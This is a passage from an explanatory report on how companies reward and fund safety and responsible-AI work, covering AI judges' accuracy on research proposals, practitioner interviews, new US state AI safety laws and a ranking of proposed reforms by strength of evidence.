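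AI judges can also be too generous. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), they approved about 65% of research proposals that human experts considered unsound. With stricter instructions, the share of unsound proposals they caught rose from about 35% to 85%. But a combined score for recognising sound and unsound proposals rose only from 49% to 57%, which suggests they also rejected many more sound ones. A strict AI judge of safety work would therefore catch more bad work but also deny credit for more good work.

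### What moves companies to invest

A reform has no effect if the company will not pay for it. Wang and colleagues asked 16 practitioners what had persuaded companies to spend more on responsible AI. All of them mentioned fear of bad press, and nearly all mentioned the law. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice*, based on interviews with 24 practitioners, also found that most companies reacted to outside pressure, partly because they had no metrics to show whether their efforts were working.

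Several practitioners kept lists of other companies' failures to use in arguments with managers. These lists partly solve the problem of showing what would have happened without the work. Because Ruth cannot identify a child her own company's chatbot would have poisoned, she could cite one poisoned by a competitor's. The best arguments combined such a story with a number, and many practitioners said the number was harder to find.

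Bad press can also discourage safety and ethics work. One practitioner's company was so afraid of criticism that it avoided talking about its efforts or doing anything visible. Good press rarely made a difference, though one company tried to live up to a public ethics award. When large technology companies cut their responsible-AI teams, some smaller competitors saw a chance to stand out. But one practitioner noted that nobody agrees on how much responsibility is enough, so a company can advertise it without doing much.

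If companies spend after failures, the people who prevent failures lose their best argument for more money. Stenberg writes that he is "jealous of those projects that shipped a horrible bug" because the attention brought some of them funding and full-time engineers. The last curl vulnerability rated high was published in October 2023, and he attributes its reputation to decades of steady checking. He expected little outside help when the flood of reports came.

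These interviews cannot show how often publicity or the law leads to more spending. Wang and colleagues asked about successes, found participants through personal networks and referrals, and did not study companies that faced a scandal and changed nothing. Two of the three researchers also worked for a company in the responsible-AI business. Still, the practitioners had made or observed the spending decisions, so they were well placed to know which arguments managers had listened to.

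### Laws that require visible safety work

New state laws give AI companies a reason to pay for some safety work before anything goes wrong, and they require documents that engineers can cite in a review. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

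| Required product | Where | Work it can make visible | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | All three states | Setting risk limits and designing tests | Good writing can hide weak tests |
| Report of a critical safety incident | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours | Detecting and investigating failures | A company that looks less finds fewer |
| Independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Testing, record-keeping and repairs | An auditor may check only that documents exist |

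If a company needs an engineer's test to keep a promise in its published framework, her manager can no longer call the test optional, and a product team that wants to skip it has to explain why to the legal department. But work that the framework does not mention may become even easier to ignore. The laws cover developers of the most powerful models and focus on severe dangers, so Ruth's company would probably not have to report a wrong dose.

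The person who writes the document may also get more credit than the people who did the work. Suppose a framework contains 40 safety commitments. Its author has a finished, public product to show at the next review, while the engineer who spent three months testing one commitment is mentioned in half a sentence, if at all. A company could require the framework to cite the test behind each commitment and name the people who ran it. An auditor could then repeat ten of the 40 tests. If two of the ten failed, the company would learn more from that than from a certificate that all 40 documents were in order.

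Paperwork can also turn colleagues against safety work. According to Wang and colleagues, engineers detested the paperwork. One practitioner used this dislike as an incentive, offering fewer compliance forms to teams that could show they had dealt with ethical concerns. This gives a product team an immediate reward for preventive work, but also a reason to make its efforts look convincing in order to avoid more forms.

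The penalties may be too small to change much on their own. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. Bad publicity after a missed report could cost far more. Nobody can yet compare conditions before and after the New York and Illinois laws, and California's has applied for less than a year. Researchers could later compare companies just above and just below New York's revenue threshold, but few AI developers are likely to be close to it.

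### Ranking the reforms

No published study has tested any of these reforms inside an AI company by comparing staff who worked under the new system with similar staff who did not. The table ranks the reforms by the strength of the evidence about their effects, so a high rank does not mean that a reform works well.

| Reform | Best evidence | Comparison | Use inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
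| Expert judgement with discussion and confidence ratings | Higher agreement among confident judges | Yes, but small and about proposals | Anthropic researchers ran the study, but not on staff reviews |
| Pay tied to injury rates | Two studies found no effect on reporting, but companies hide many injuries | Yes, but poor at detecting hidden injuries | No published test |
| Payment per fault | Seven years of curl's records | Partial, with other open-source projects | Anthropic runs bounties for outsiders |
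| Rotas for thankless tasks | Experiments on volunteering | Of the problem, not the remedy | No published test |
| Rewards for code review | Developers' opinions of what helped | No | In use at a large software company |
| Security in reviews and executive pay | Microsoft's progress reports | No | In use at Microsoft, which also develops AI |
| Launch approval and time-boxes | Interviews | No | In use at some companies |
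| Separate career ladders | Economic theory and interviews | No | In use at some companies |
| State safety laws | Too recent to judge | No | California's law already applies |

The reform at the top would also be among the easiest to test, because a company could test it without changing anyone's pay. Two panels of engineers could rate the same 50 files of safety work. One panel would score them alone, and the other would discuss them, revise its scores and report its confidence. If the second panel's confident ratings matched those of a third, independent panel much more often than the first panel's did, the company would have a reason to use that method when it next awards bonuses.
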